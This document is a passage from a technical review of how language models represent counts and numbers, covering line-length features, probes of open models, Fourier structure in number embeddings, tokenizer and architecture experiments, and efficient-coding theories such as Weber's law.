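|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.00 |
| 45 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0.20 |

Gurnee and colleagues also found the ripples in a simulation without language. It placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The ripples therefore do not depend on language. They do little harm in the language model because attention strongly favours the best match.

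### Open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activity, so the 2026 follow-up studies used models whose weights are public. The broadest is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. The probe in this table is linear, as in Haiku:

| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
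|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |

Most of these models represent the count along a smooth, ordered curve, and T-Tech also found features that respond most strongly near a particular count, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. But compared with Haiku, the count is clearest in later layers, and most of the variance lies in three dimensions rather than six. Part of this difference may come from the test, because T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

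Size alone does not explain which models succeed. The largest GPT-2 got 19.7 per cent of newlines right, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more, which is plausible, but the two families differ in other ways too. Having a count that a probe can read is not sufficient either. The probe worked about equally well in both Pythia models, yet the larger one was nearly twice as accurate at predicting newlines, perhaps because it is better at comparing the count with the line width or at predicting the next word.

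T-Tech's probes are correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main dimensions of its count curve made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model in two ways, either on correct newlines or only to bring its internal counts closer to an ideal helix:

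| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on newlines | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, although the model received no feedback on its newlines. But the version with the best helix did not have the fewest errors, and inserting either trained model's helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Training on the helix must therefore have also reduced the error by changing something else in the model.

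*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar mechanism in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model writes a sentence with a set number of words, three attention heads in layer 18 respond more strongly as the end approaches. The model can also infer a target length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will end at about the same point. When the researchers replaced the activity at the ends of the first two strings with activity from shorter strings, the model predicted an earlier end for the third.

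In these heads, the curves for position and target length align much as the curves for count and width do in Haiku, and they show the same ringing. The alignment is more informative than the ringing, since any smooth code squeezed into a few dimensions is likely to ring. The same heads also seem to be active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, though the researchers selected these examples by hand. This is not an independent replication, because all three researchers knew of the Haiku result when they worked on the study, and Gurnee and Ameisen had led the earlier work.

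The pattern extends only partly to other ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. A single dimension accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance for table columns and for bracket nesting depth. The bracket result is weaker than that figure suggests, because in their example depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical representations and only depth 0 was clearly different. Indentation in code needed two or three dimensions. Attention heads rearranged the representation of indentation much more in Qwen than in Gemma, while keeping the levels in order.

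Bassi and Tomar found no orderly curve for written numbers grouped by power of ten, which seems to conflict with the compressed scale in the previous section. Their numbers came from ordinary web text, where being used as dates, prices or other things could obscure the effect of size, whereas Cacioli averaged over a few fixed sentences.

### Place cells and Weber's law

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. On a straight track, different place cells fire on different stretches, much as the features respond to different parts of a line of text. They also compare the features that detect the end of a line to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall.

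The features resemble place cells in their tuning curves, but a place cell is a single neuron, whereas each feature is a pattern that a dictionary extracted from the activity of many units. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with similar ranges, so the ranges are not specific to one dictionary. Still, some features split further. Three of them cover about 20 to 45 characters, but one responds more strongly to long lines and another responds mainly near the end of a line.

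The features' ranges also widen as the count grows, as the tuning of number neurons does in animals. Gurnee and colleagues note this similarity but do not fit a curve to the widths, so they do not establish how fast the ranges widen. Under Weber's law, the upper end of each range should be a constant multiple of the lower end. For the approximate ranges they mention (20–45, 35–55 and 45–65), the multiples are 2.3, 1.6 and 1.4. These figures are too rough to rule out the law, but they do not support it.

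Two other results suggest that the widening is mild. A curve built from evenly spaced waves, which ignores widening, captured at most 10 per cent less of the variance in Haiku's counts than the best curve with the same number of dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, T-Tech found that the angle around the helix grew almost in proportion to the count (R² = 0.98). If the angle followed the logarithm of the count, a straight line would fit with an R² of only about 0.8. The helix makes about one turn over the 150 characters, so it is a magnitude code rather than a periodic one.

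Accumulated error could explain some of the widening without Weber's law. Haiku estimates the count from tokens of varying length, and each token can add a small error. If these errors are independent, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With a typical error of one character per token, it would be 3 characters after 9 tokens and 6 after 36. Under Weber's law, an error of 3 characters after 9 tokens would grow to 12 after 36. Errors that all go the same way, for instance because a line has unusually long words, would add up in proportion to the count and could look like Weber's law. Accumulation is a less natural explanation for the widening in monkeys, which see all the dots at once.

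Large counts are also rarer, since every line passes 10 characters but only wide lines reach 140. Both the model and the dictionary may therefore represent large counts less precisely. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure each feature's width and plot it against its preferred count. Weber's law predicts a straight line through the origin, while independent errors would produce a curve that flattens. Researchers could then repeat the measurement on text made only of four-character tokens, where the widening should nearly disappear if varying token lengths cause it.

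## Do shared codes come from the data, the task or the network?

Language models from different developers have very similar embeddings for numbers. Part of this similarity comes from how often people write each number, which produces a periodic pattern in almost any system that learns from text. A more useful kind of similarity, which lets a simple probe recover a number's last digit, also depends on the network, its training procedure and its tokenizer.

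### How closely do the models agree?

*Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. All eight give each integer from 0 to 999 its own token. In a representational similarity analysis (RSA), every pair of models matched more closely for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

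Štefánik and colleagues also compared the models' Fourier spectra. A Fourier transform describes how the embeddings change from 0 to 999 as a sum of waves, and the spectrum gives each wave's strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the highest number that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little. But chance can't explain the agreement. A sequence of 1,000 numbers has about 500 distinct frequencies, and two random selections of 63 would share only about eight.

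In a revised version titled *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026) called these representations "almost perfectly universal". That claim goes further than the evidence, because the models are all centred on English and share a type of tokenizer and probably much of their training text. The study also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including a known exception.

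Hu and colleagues reported that representations of the numbers 1 to 9 agreed closely. After they rotated and rescaled one set to fit another, the remaining mismatch averaged 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. But they describe this as a comparison between tasks, such as counting and adding, so it is weaker evidence that different models agree.

### An accurate model with irregular embeddings

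The exception is *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built waves of many frequencies into their probe, which then only had to learn how to match an embedding to those waves. Each number has just one embedding, so they tested the probe on numbers left out of its training. In most of the models, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters, the probe identified nearly every number exactly. It identified none when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

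The probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little regularity. Yet this model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. The smaller OLMo 2 13B, whose embeddings show clear waves, got more additions wrong, at 0.21 per cent, but fewer subtractions, at 0.17 per cent.

A model can therefore add accurately without regular, wave-like embeddings. It might still build a periodic code in later layers, which Kadlčík and colleagues did not probe in this model. The smaller models in the same family do have the usual pattern, which suggests that training on similar text does not guarantee similar embeddings.

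### Two kinds of convergence

Comparing trained models can't show why they have similar number codes, because the models have so much else in common. Fu and colleagues therefore trained their own networks, changing one factor at a time. They also distinguished two kinds of convergence. Spectral convergence means that the Fourier spectra of different systems' number embeddings peak at the same periods. Geometric convergence means that the embeddings are arranged so that a linear probe can read a number's residue.

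Spectral convergence was extremely common. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every pretrained system tested, including transformers such as Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs such as Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. They even appeared when the researchers replaced each numeral's embedding with a single number, the numeral's frequency in the training text. People presumably write round numbers such as 20 and 50 more often than their neighbours, so the frequencies rise and fall at regular intervals.

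A probe could not recover any residue from these frequencies better than chance. This makes sense because 21 and 23, for example, may both be rare, and their frequencies alone would not distinguish them.

### Why a peak is not enough

The difference between a peak and a readable residue has a precise mathematical form. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, and let N be the number of embeddings, here 1,000. The wave at frequency ν has the coefficient

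F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn),

where the sum runs over all the numbers from 0 to N − 1. The Fourier power at period T, written Φ_T, is the total of |F(ν)|² at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. It includes the higher frequencies because a pattern that repeats every ten numbers need not be a single smooth wave.

The next step is to sort the numbers into classes by their residue modulo T. For T = 10, there are ten classes of 100 numbers, one for each last digit. The between-class scatter, S_B, measures how far the average embeddings of the classes lie from the overall average. The within-class scatter, S_W, measures how far the embeddings in each class lie from that class's average. Both are matrices that record the spread in every direction, and the trace, Tr, gives the total.

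Fu and colleagues prove that Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N. A peak at period 10 therefore means that the averages for the ten last digits differ, but the numbers can still scatter so widely around those averages that the classes overlap.

Their theorem turns this into two claims:

- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can read the residue better than by guessing.
- However large Φ_T is, there are embeddings from which no linear probe can read the residue more than slightly better than by guessing.

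The first claim is a little too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, so Φ_2 is zero, but guessing "even" for negative values and "odd" for positive ones is right for four of the six numbers. The claim holds for logistic regression, the type of probe the researchers used. When the classes are equally large and have the same average embedding, the best-fitting logistic regression ignores the embedding and gives every class the same probability.

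They prove the other claim with a simple example. They write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the residue and m counts the complete blocks of T below n. For T = 10, the number 17 has r = 7 and m = 1. They then place the numbers on a line at e(n) = Ar + Bm, where A sets the spacing between residues and B the spacing between blocks. This table shows what happens when A is 5 and B changes:

| | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
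|---|---|---|
| Position of 17 | 35.03 | 66 |
| Position of 18 | 40.03 | 71 |
| Position of 27 | 35.06 | 97 |
| Scatter between classes | 206 | 206 |
| Scatter within classes | 0.75 | about 801,000 |
| Best possible accuracy for the last digit | 100% | 10.9% |

With the small B, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43. With the large B, numbers with different last digits are mixed together along the line. For example, 17 lies between 20 (at 62) and 21 (at 67). A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten stretches, one for each digit, and any long stretch contains every last digit about equally often. Yet the peak at period 10 is exactly as high as with the small B, because B shifts the averages of all ten classes by the same amount.

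The example works because both terms share one direction. If the residue had its own direction, a probe could use that and ignore the rest. So in a real embedding, with about a thousand dimensions, it matters whether the periodic signal lies in directions where the classes are tight or in ones where they are spread out.

Fu and colleagues also calculate how much class separation can vary for a given peak. They measure separation as the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter along the direction that separates the classes best. This ratio is at most Φ_T / (N · λ), where λ is the within-class scatter in the direction where it is smallest. It is at least that maximum divided by (T − 1) · cond(S_W), where the condition number cond(S_W) is the largest within-class scatter in any direction divided by λ. In one of their networks, cond(S_W) was 8,569, so for T = 10 the highest and lowest possible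 ratios differ by a factor of about 77,000.

### Changing the training text

For the main experiments, the researchers trained networks with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using the Llama-3 tokenizer. They tested each probe on numbers it had not seen in training. The scores below are percentage accuracies corrected for guessing (κ), where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

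They kept the network and the training procedure the same and removed different kinds of information from the text:

| Change | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None (1,024 tokens of context) | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens of context | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens of context | 51.7 |
| 4 tokens of context | 47.4 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
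| 2 tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Each number drawn at random | chance |

In the last version, the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how common each number was. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed, but the probe could no longer recover the residues. Number frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the peaks in a trained network. This is probably because these networks use the same embeddings to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, and common tokens need higher scores in almost any context. None of the experiments made all numbers equally common while keeping their contexts, so it is unclear whether the peaks could also arise without uneven number frequencies.

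The contextual information that readable residues need comes from more than one source. Swapping numbers between documents kept realistic sequences of numbers but put them in unrelated text, so the remaining score of 28.8 must come from the way numbers follow one another. When the network had access to only one number at a time, it had to rely on the surrounding words, and the score was 45.0. The network does much better with both sources. The one-number version also shortened the context, which may explain part of its lower score.

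Explaining how surrounding words could reveal a number's last digit requires looking at the statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a 2026 paper on dates and places, mathematically derives wave-shaped embeddings from how often words occur together.

The scores also show that a linear probe measures how a network arranges information as well as whether the information is there. In the unmodified run, the probe scored 85.4 for the last digit but only 63.5 for the residue mod 5. The last digit determines the residue mod 5, so the information was available more often than the lower score suggests. The network had apparently separated the ten last digits without arranging those that share a residue, such as 2 and 7 or 3 and 8, so that a linear probe could group them.

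### Changing the network

The type of network mattered as much as the text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary. An LSTM trained on the same text had higher peaks than the transformer, but its probe scores were near chance for every residue. Its ratio of between-class to within-class scatter in the best direction was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Using 4 layers instead of 12 did not improve the LSTM's results.

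Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer designs that also read one token at a time and carry a running summary, scored nearly as high as the transformer, so sequential reading does not explain the original LSTM's chance-level scores. Unlike that LSTM, both have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, its scores rose from chance to 85 for distinguishing odd from even numbers and to 39 for the last digit. The condition number of its within-class scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

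This is good evidence that architecture affects the code, because the researchers changed only one part of the network. But that part may have nothing to do with numbers specifically. Residual connections make deep networks easier to train in general, and the original LSTM seems to have learned little about numbers beyond their frequencies. The researchers trained all the networks on the same text but did not match them by how well they learned to predict it. Comparing them at equal prediction accuracy would show whether the LSTM is biased against this code or is just a weaker learner.

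The researchers also compared two optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. AdamW is the long-standing standard, and Muon is a newer alternative. The table shows the scores for the last digit:

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The peaks were nearly the same with either optimizer. Muon made the residues easier to read in two of the three networks, but not in the third. The researchers trained the LSTM with AdamW, so the fairest comparison is with the transformer's 72.1 under AdamW rather than its 85.4 under Muon.

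Two simpler methods, word2vec and PPMI, scored 29.3 and 27.1 when trained on the same text, which puts them between the LSTM and the other networks. Word2vec learns a vector for each word by predicting its neighbours, and PPMI calculates how much more often words occur together than chance would predict. The transformer scored 45.0 even when it was given only one number at a time, so it learns more from the surrounding words than these methods learn from words and numbers together.

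### Larger models and other periods

The controlled networks are small, so Fu and colleagues also probed eight pretrained models. All of them scored above 98 for the periods 2, 5 and 10, but they differed for periods that share no factor with 10:

| Model | Period 3 | Period 7 | Period 9 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | −10 | −13 | −9 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34 | −7 | −3 | 100 |
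| Mamba-2.8B | 99 | 6 | 31 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74 | −10 | −1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | −10 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 99 | 84 | 92 | 100 |

(Negative scores are slightly worse than chance.)

These results are hard to explain by the decimal system alone. You can't tell from the last digit whether a number is a multiple of 3 or 7, so the models must have learned these residues from something else. Residues are generally more readable in larger models, but they are more readable in Mamba-2.8B than in the slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B, so size is not the only influence. The controlled networks were near chance for these periods after 10 billion tokens, but they may still have been at an early stage of learning. The LSTM's scores may be low for the same reason.

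The researchers also tested numbers up to 999,999, which the models split into two or three tokens. Most models again scored above 97 for the periods 2, 5 and 10, and all of them were at chance for 7, though this test did not include DeepSeek-V3. The probe read the activity at the last token, which contains the last digit, and that digit is enough to get the periods 2, 5 and 10 right. The scores of 96 to 100 for the period 100 are stronger evidence that the models combine information across tokens, because this period depends on the last two digits and the last token sometimes contains only one.

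The researchers also tested whether readable residues help with arithmetic. They gave the network trained on ordinary text and the one trained on randomly drawn numbers further training on sums of 6-digit and 9-digit numbers. The first network learned faster. But the second had also missed almost everything else that text reveals about numbers, including their order, so its slower learning could have several causes.

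### Learning from sums alone

A network can also learn readable residues without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three. In the other, every number and sum was at most 999 and fitted into one token. They trained each version with both optimizers and two random starts.

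With long numbers, both optimizers led to the same peaks and nearly perfect scores for the periods 2, 5 and 10. A probe that looks for a circle placed 84 per cent of numbers at the right last digit. With short numbers, the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random start, the residues were unreadable, and the same probe was right 11 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing. With AdamW, one network learned the training examples and later suddenly learned to solve new sums, while the other never learned to solve new ones.

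The explanation is that adding long numbers in pieces is a form of clock arithmetic. Take 5,700 + 8,600 = 14,300. The last three digits of the two numbers add up to 1,300, but the last token of the answer has to be 300, with 1 carried to the next token. Each output token is therefore

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1,000,

where a and b are the matching pieces of the two numbers. A circle whose period divides 1,000, such as 2, 5 or 10, wraps around correctly in this calculation and so helps to find the answer, much as it does in the small networks that add modulo 113. These networks also use the same embeddings for input and output, so the need to produce the right residue affects the embeddings directly.

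When every sum fits into one token, no sum wraps around, so 300 + 400 = 700 is correct modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 or with no modulus. Many internal codes can solve such problems, and the optimizer and the random starting weights influence which one, if any, a network learns.

The two versions also differ in how often problems repeat. There are only about 500,000 pairs of short numbers, so the networks saw each pair roughly a thousand times, which encourages memorization. A follow-up experiment partly addresses this by using sums of 6-digit numbers with two tokenizers, one that splits numbers into groups of three digits and one that gives most numbers a single token. Only the network with the three-digit groups developed the usual peaks and readable residues. The problems were the same, but the other tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens, and each appears far less often in training.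 Rare tokens may account for some of the difference.

### The tokenizer as part of the task

The tokenizer affects both a network's input and the output it has to produce. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated these effects. They trained small transformers to add 3-digit numbers in four versions of the task, with the input as either single digits or whole numbers, and the output as either one too. They reversed the digits so that the units came first and the network could compute each digit of the answer without looking ahead. They trained each version from ten random starts.

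The form of the output mattered most. Networks that gave the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, whether they had received digits or whole numbers, while those that produced the whole answer as one token learned unreliably. This fits Fu and colleagues' results for short sums. Producing one digit is also a modular problem, since each digit of the answer is a sum modulo 10.

The form of the input still had some effect. The table shows the accuracy of the five best networks in each version:

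| Input | Output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

Among the networks that produced whole numbers, the best were much more accurate if they received digits. Baeumel and colleagues describe the results as largely independent of the input, but that description fits the speed and reliability of learning better than these accuracies.

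The output format also affected what the networks represented. Baeumel and colleagues probed the activity at the equals sign, just before the answer. In networks that produced whole numbers, a probe could read all three digits of the answer by the last layer, though it read the units digit less reliably when the input was also whole numbers. In networks that produced digits, the probe could read only the units digit, which these networks produced first, and its accuracy on the other two digits stayed near chance.

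The networks represented later digits when the task required them. In the usual order, the hundreds digit comes first and depends on whether the tens produce a carry. Training networks in this order, with whole-number input and digit output, raised the probe's accuracy from 12 to 69 per cent for the second digit of the answer and from 18 to 56 per cent for the third.

These experiments support treating the tokenizer as part of the task. Two language models that split numerals differently have to solve different problems, even if they train on the same text, so a difference between their number codes need not come from their architectures. The experiments do not directly show where periodic embeddings come from, because they test which digits of the answer a network computes.

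### Other number bases

If the task determines the periods, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues found this in networks trained on 6-digit addition, where moving from base 10 to base 15 replaced the readable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 with residues modulo 3, 5 and 15. This is the clearest evidence that the periods can come from the structure of the task, because the preference for 3 came from neither the designers nor human text.

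In base 16, the peaks appeared at seemingly arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance, even when telling odd numbers from even ones. The researchers explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A network can split addition mod 10 into two smaller problems, mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into mod 3 and mod 5. It cannot split addition mod 16 this way, because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and the theorem requires factors with no common divisor greater than 1.

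This explanation is incomplete. Addition modulo 113 cannot be split either, because 113 is prime, but the networks that learned it still developed clear periodic codes, at frequencies that varied with the random start. A network working in base 16 could use similar periodic codes, which would produce peaks at arbitrary frequencies without a readable residue mod 2. The negative result may therefore reflect a different periodic code rather than the absence of one. It also matters whether the base-16 network learned to add accurately, since a network that fails at the task would not be expected to form a useful code.

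### Task structure or inductive bias?

The experiments point to different causes for the peaks and for the readable residues:

| Factor | Change | Peaks | Readable residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | keep only the frequency of each number | remain | lost |
| Data | swap numbers between documents | remain | weaker (85 to 29) |
| Architecture | LSTM instead of transformer | remain | lost, partly restored by residual connections |
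| Optimizer | AdamW instead of Muon, on text | remain | weaker in two networks, slightly stronger in one |
| Tokenizer | one token per number, in 6-digit addition | lost | lost |
| Task | base 15 instead of base 10 | not compared | for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10 |

For models trained on text, the data are enough to explain the peaks, which is why Fu and colleagues call the peaks "a weak diagnostic". Readable residues require both suitable data and a network that can use that data. They disappear from a transformer when the contexts are removed, and from an LSTM even when the contexts are intact. Dividing the code into a share from the data and a share from inductive bias therefore makes little sense, because each matters only if the other is in place.

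In arithmetic, the relative influence of the task and the network depends on how tightly the task restricts the solution. Long sums have a modular structure that led both optimizers to the same code. Short sums allow many solutions, so small differences in training have a large effect. This suggests that inductive bias matters most when the task allows several solutions. But all the networks in the arithmetic experiments were transformers, so a bias they share could also have contributed to the common code. Training an LSTM without residual connections on 9-digit sums would help test this. If it learned to add and developed readable residues, the task would be a more convincing explanation.

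Fu and colleagues describe both kinds of agreement as convergent evolution. The comparison fits the peaks less well, because every system that learns from text can copy them from the same source, which is closer to inheritance. The networks trained only on sums are a better example. They learned the periods 2, 5 and 10 without any human text, although the researchers who wrote the problems had chosen base 10.

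## Can the statistics of number use predict these codes?

Two theories derive internal codes from statistics. Efficient coding uses how often each quantity occurs to predict how finely a system should represent it. The symmetry theory uses which words occur near each other to predict the shape their embeddings form. They help explain why number codes are compressed and curved, but neither predicts the periods 2, 5 and 10.

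### Matching precision to frequency

Efficient coding is the idea that a nervous system with limited resources should convey as much information as possible about what it usually encounters. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* describes a test that Laughlin published in 1981. Certain cells in the blowfly's eye respond to contrast, but each can produce only a limited number of distinguishable responses. A cell conveys the most information if it uses all of them equally often. A contrast higher than 70 per cent of those the fly encounters should therefore produce 70 per cent of the maximum response. Laughlin measured contrasts in the fly's natural surroundings, and the cells' responses closely matched this prediction, which had no adjustable parameters.

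Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, extended the idea to many cells with peaked tuning curves. Suppose a quantity s occurs with probability p(s), and the brain has N cells that together can fire at most R impulses per second on average. Let d(s) be the density of cells that prefer values near s, and g(s) the strength of their responses. Tuning curves are narrower where cells are denser, so neighbouring curves always overlap by the same amount.

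The precision of the whole population at s is then proportional to d(s)² · g(s). This measure of precision, the Fisher information, depends on the square of the curves' steepness, and doubling the density makes each curve twice as steep. The best code maximizes

∫ p(s) · log(d(s)² · g(s)) ds,

where the densities must add up to N and the average response must equal R.

To see what this means for the density, imagine adding a few cells near one value. Because of the logarithm, the benefit is proportional to p(s)/d(s), so it is larger for common quantities and smaller where there are already many cells. In the best code this ratio is the same everywhere, since otherwise moving some cells would improve the code. The solution is

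d(s) = N · p(s),

with the same response strength for all cells. If small numbers occurred 75 per cent of the time and large ones 25 per cent, 75 of 100 cells should represent the small ones.

The smallest difference an observer can detect is proportional to one divided by the square root of the Fisher information, so here it is proportional to 1/p(s). If the frequency p(s) falls as 1/s, this threshold grows in proportion to s, which is Weber's law. A quantity's position on the internal scale is the number of cells between the smallest quantity and s. Because the density of cells also falls as 1/s, this total grows as log s. For example, 300 cells covering the numbers from 1 to 1,000 would be divided into 100 for 1 to 10, 100 for 10 to 100, and 100 for 100 to 1,000.

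The tuning curves would also widen in proportion to the preferred number and be symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, much like those Nieder and Miller found in monkeys. But the prediction requires knowing how often monkeys encounter each number of objects, which is much harder to measure than how often a number appears in text.

### Why the goal matters

Weber's law does not follow from the 1/s distribution alone. It also depends on what the system is trying to achieve and which resources are limited. The table combines results from Ganguli and Simoncelli with others by Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2021), which *Principles of perceptual representation* summarizes:

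| Goal | Threshold is proportional to | Rise in threshold from 10 to 100, if frequency falls as 1/s |
|---|---|---|
| Convey the most information | 1/p | 10 times |
| Make the most correct choices between two quantities | 1/p | 10 times |
| Minimize squared error, with limited total precision | 1/p^(1/3) | 2.2 times |
| Minimize squared error, with limited cells and impulses | 1/p^(1/4) | 1.8 times |

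Only the first two goals lead to Weber's law.

In *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016), Ganguli and Simoncelli tested the information goal on two features of sound and three of vision, including pitch and the orientation of edges. They estimated how common each value was from recordings and photographs. For the speed of moving images, they instead inferred this from people's thresholds. For the four features with suitable data, the theory explained 40 to 69 per cent of the variation in the width of cells' tuning curves. Curves with two extra adjustable parameters did only slightly better, and a goal of minimizing discrimination thresholds fitted the data far less well. The results support the general principle well, but the study did not test number.

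Efficient coding also does not determine whether cells should have peaked or monotonic curves, since Ganguli and Simoncelli's 2014 paper covers both. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) argue that monotonic units would be best for comparing numbers in an idealized model. Yet they found units with peaked curves in all 17 language models they examined, which ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The proportion of peaked to monotonic units also depended on how they selected units, because ranking units by their linear correlation with number leaves out those that peak in the middle.

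### Limited information in people

Cheyette and Piantadosi (2020), in *A unified account of numerosity perception*, derived the best representation of number for an observer with a limited capacity for information. Such an observer would be nearly perfect up to about four items, and its error for larger sets would grow in proportion to their number. A single system could therefore produce both patterns, without the separate system for small sets that other researchers have proposed. In four experiments with 100 people each, Cheyette and Piantadosi varied how much information was available, and people's estimates changed much as the model predicted.

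In *Efficient coding of numbers explains decision bias and noise*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2022) asked participants to compare the averages of two series of numbers, and changed the distribution of the numbers between blocks of trials. Participants represented rare numbers less precisely than common ones. This is stronger evidence for efficient coding than a match between existing statistics and an existing code, because the researchers controlled the statistics. But the experiment shows how people adjust during an experiment, and the compressed scale in monkeys and untrained crows could have a different origin.

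### Number frequencies in text

To test efficient coding in language models, Cacioli counted 6,046,515 mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The frequency of an integer s fell roughly as 1/s^0.773, which is slower than 1/s. On this curve, 10 appears about six times as often as 100, compared with ten times as often under 1/s.

A single curve describes the frequencies of these numbers only roughly. Cacioli also found that their first digits followed Benford's law to within one or two percentage points. Under this law, about 30 per cent of numbers start with 1 and about 5 per cent with 9. If frequency followed the fitted curve exactly, only about 26 per cent would start with 1. The actual distribution must therefore deviate from the curve, for example through extra mentions of 10 and 100.

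Cacioli argues that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 leads to an approximately logarithmic code. But under Ganguli and Simoncelli's rule, only an exponent of 1 gives a logarithm. An exponent of 0.773 gives

∫ s^(−0.773) ds ∝ s^0.227,

while the exponent that Cacioli fitted to the models' representations was about 0.01, which is almost indistinguishable from a logarithm. The table shows how far along each scale 10 and 100 would be, as a share of the distance from 1 to 1,000:

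| Scale | Position of 10 | Position of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 33% | 67% |
| s^0.01 (fitted to the models) | 33% | 66% |
| s^0.227 (from the text frequencies) | 18% | 49% |
| s^0.5 (if the text exponent were 0.5) | 7% | 29% |
| Linear | 1% | 10% |

The rule correctly predicts that the models compress large numbers, but it underestimates how much. AlQuabeh and colleagues' measurements also suggest this. On the s^0.227 scale, each tenfold step would be 1.69 times as long as the one before, but in their analysis of the main pattern of activity, this ratio was between 0.54 and 1.33 in all six models.

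Part of the gap may come from the measurements. The fitted exponent was 0.01 in every model, so 0.01 may be the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. The models also represent how many digits a number has, which makes the scale look more logarithmic. The web documents are only a substitute for the models' training text.

Cacioli suggests two other reasons for the strong compression. Language models do not face the brain's energy limits, and they have to fit numbers into the same space as everything else they represent. The lack of energy limits does not convincingly explain the compression under this theory, because N and R change the precision of the whole code but not the shape of the scale. Choosing another goal from the earlier table does not help explain it either. Minimizing squared error with limited total precision, for instance, would give a scale of about s^0.74, which is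 much closer to linear.

A more basic problem is that language models learn to predict text, not to convey as much information as possible about quantities. The frequency of numbers may help explain why the models compress them, but the rule does not explain how much they compress them.

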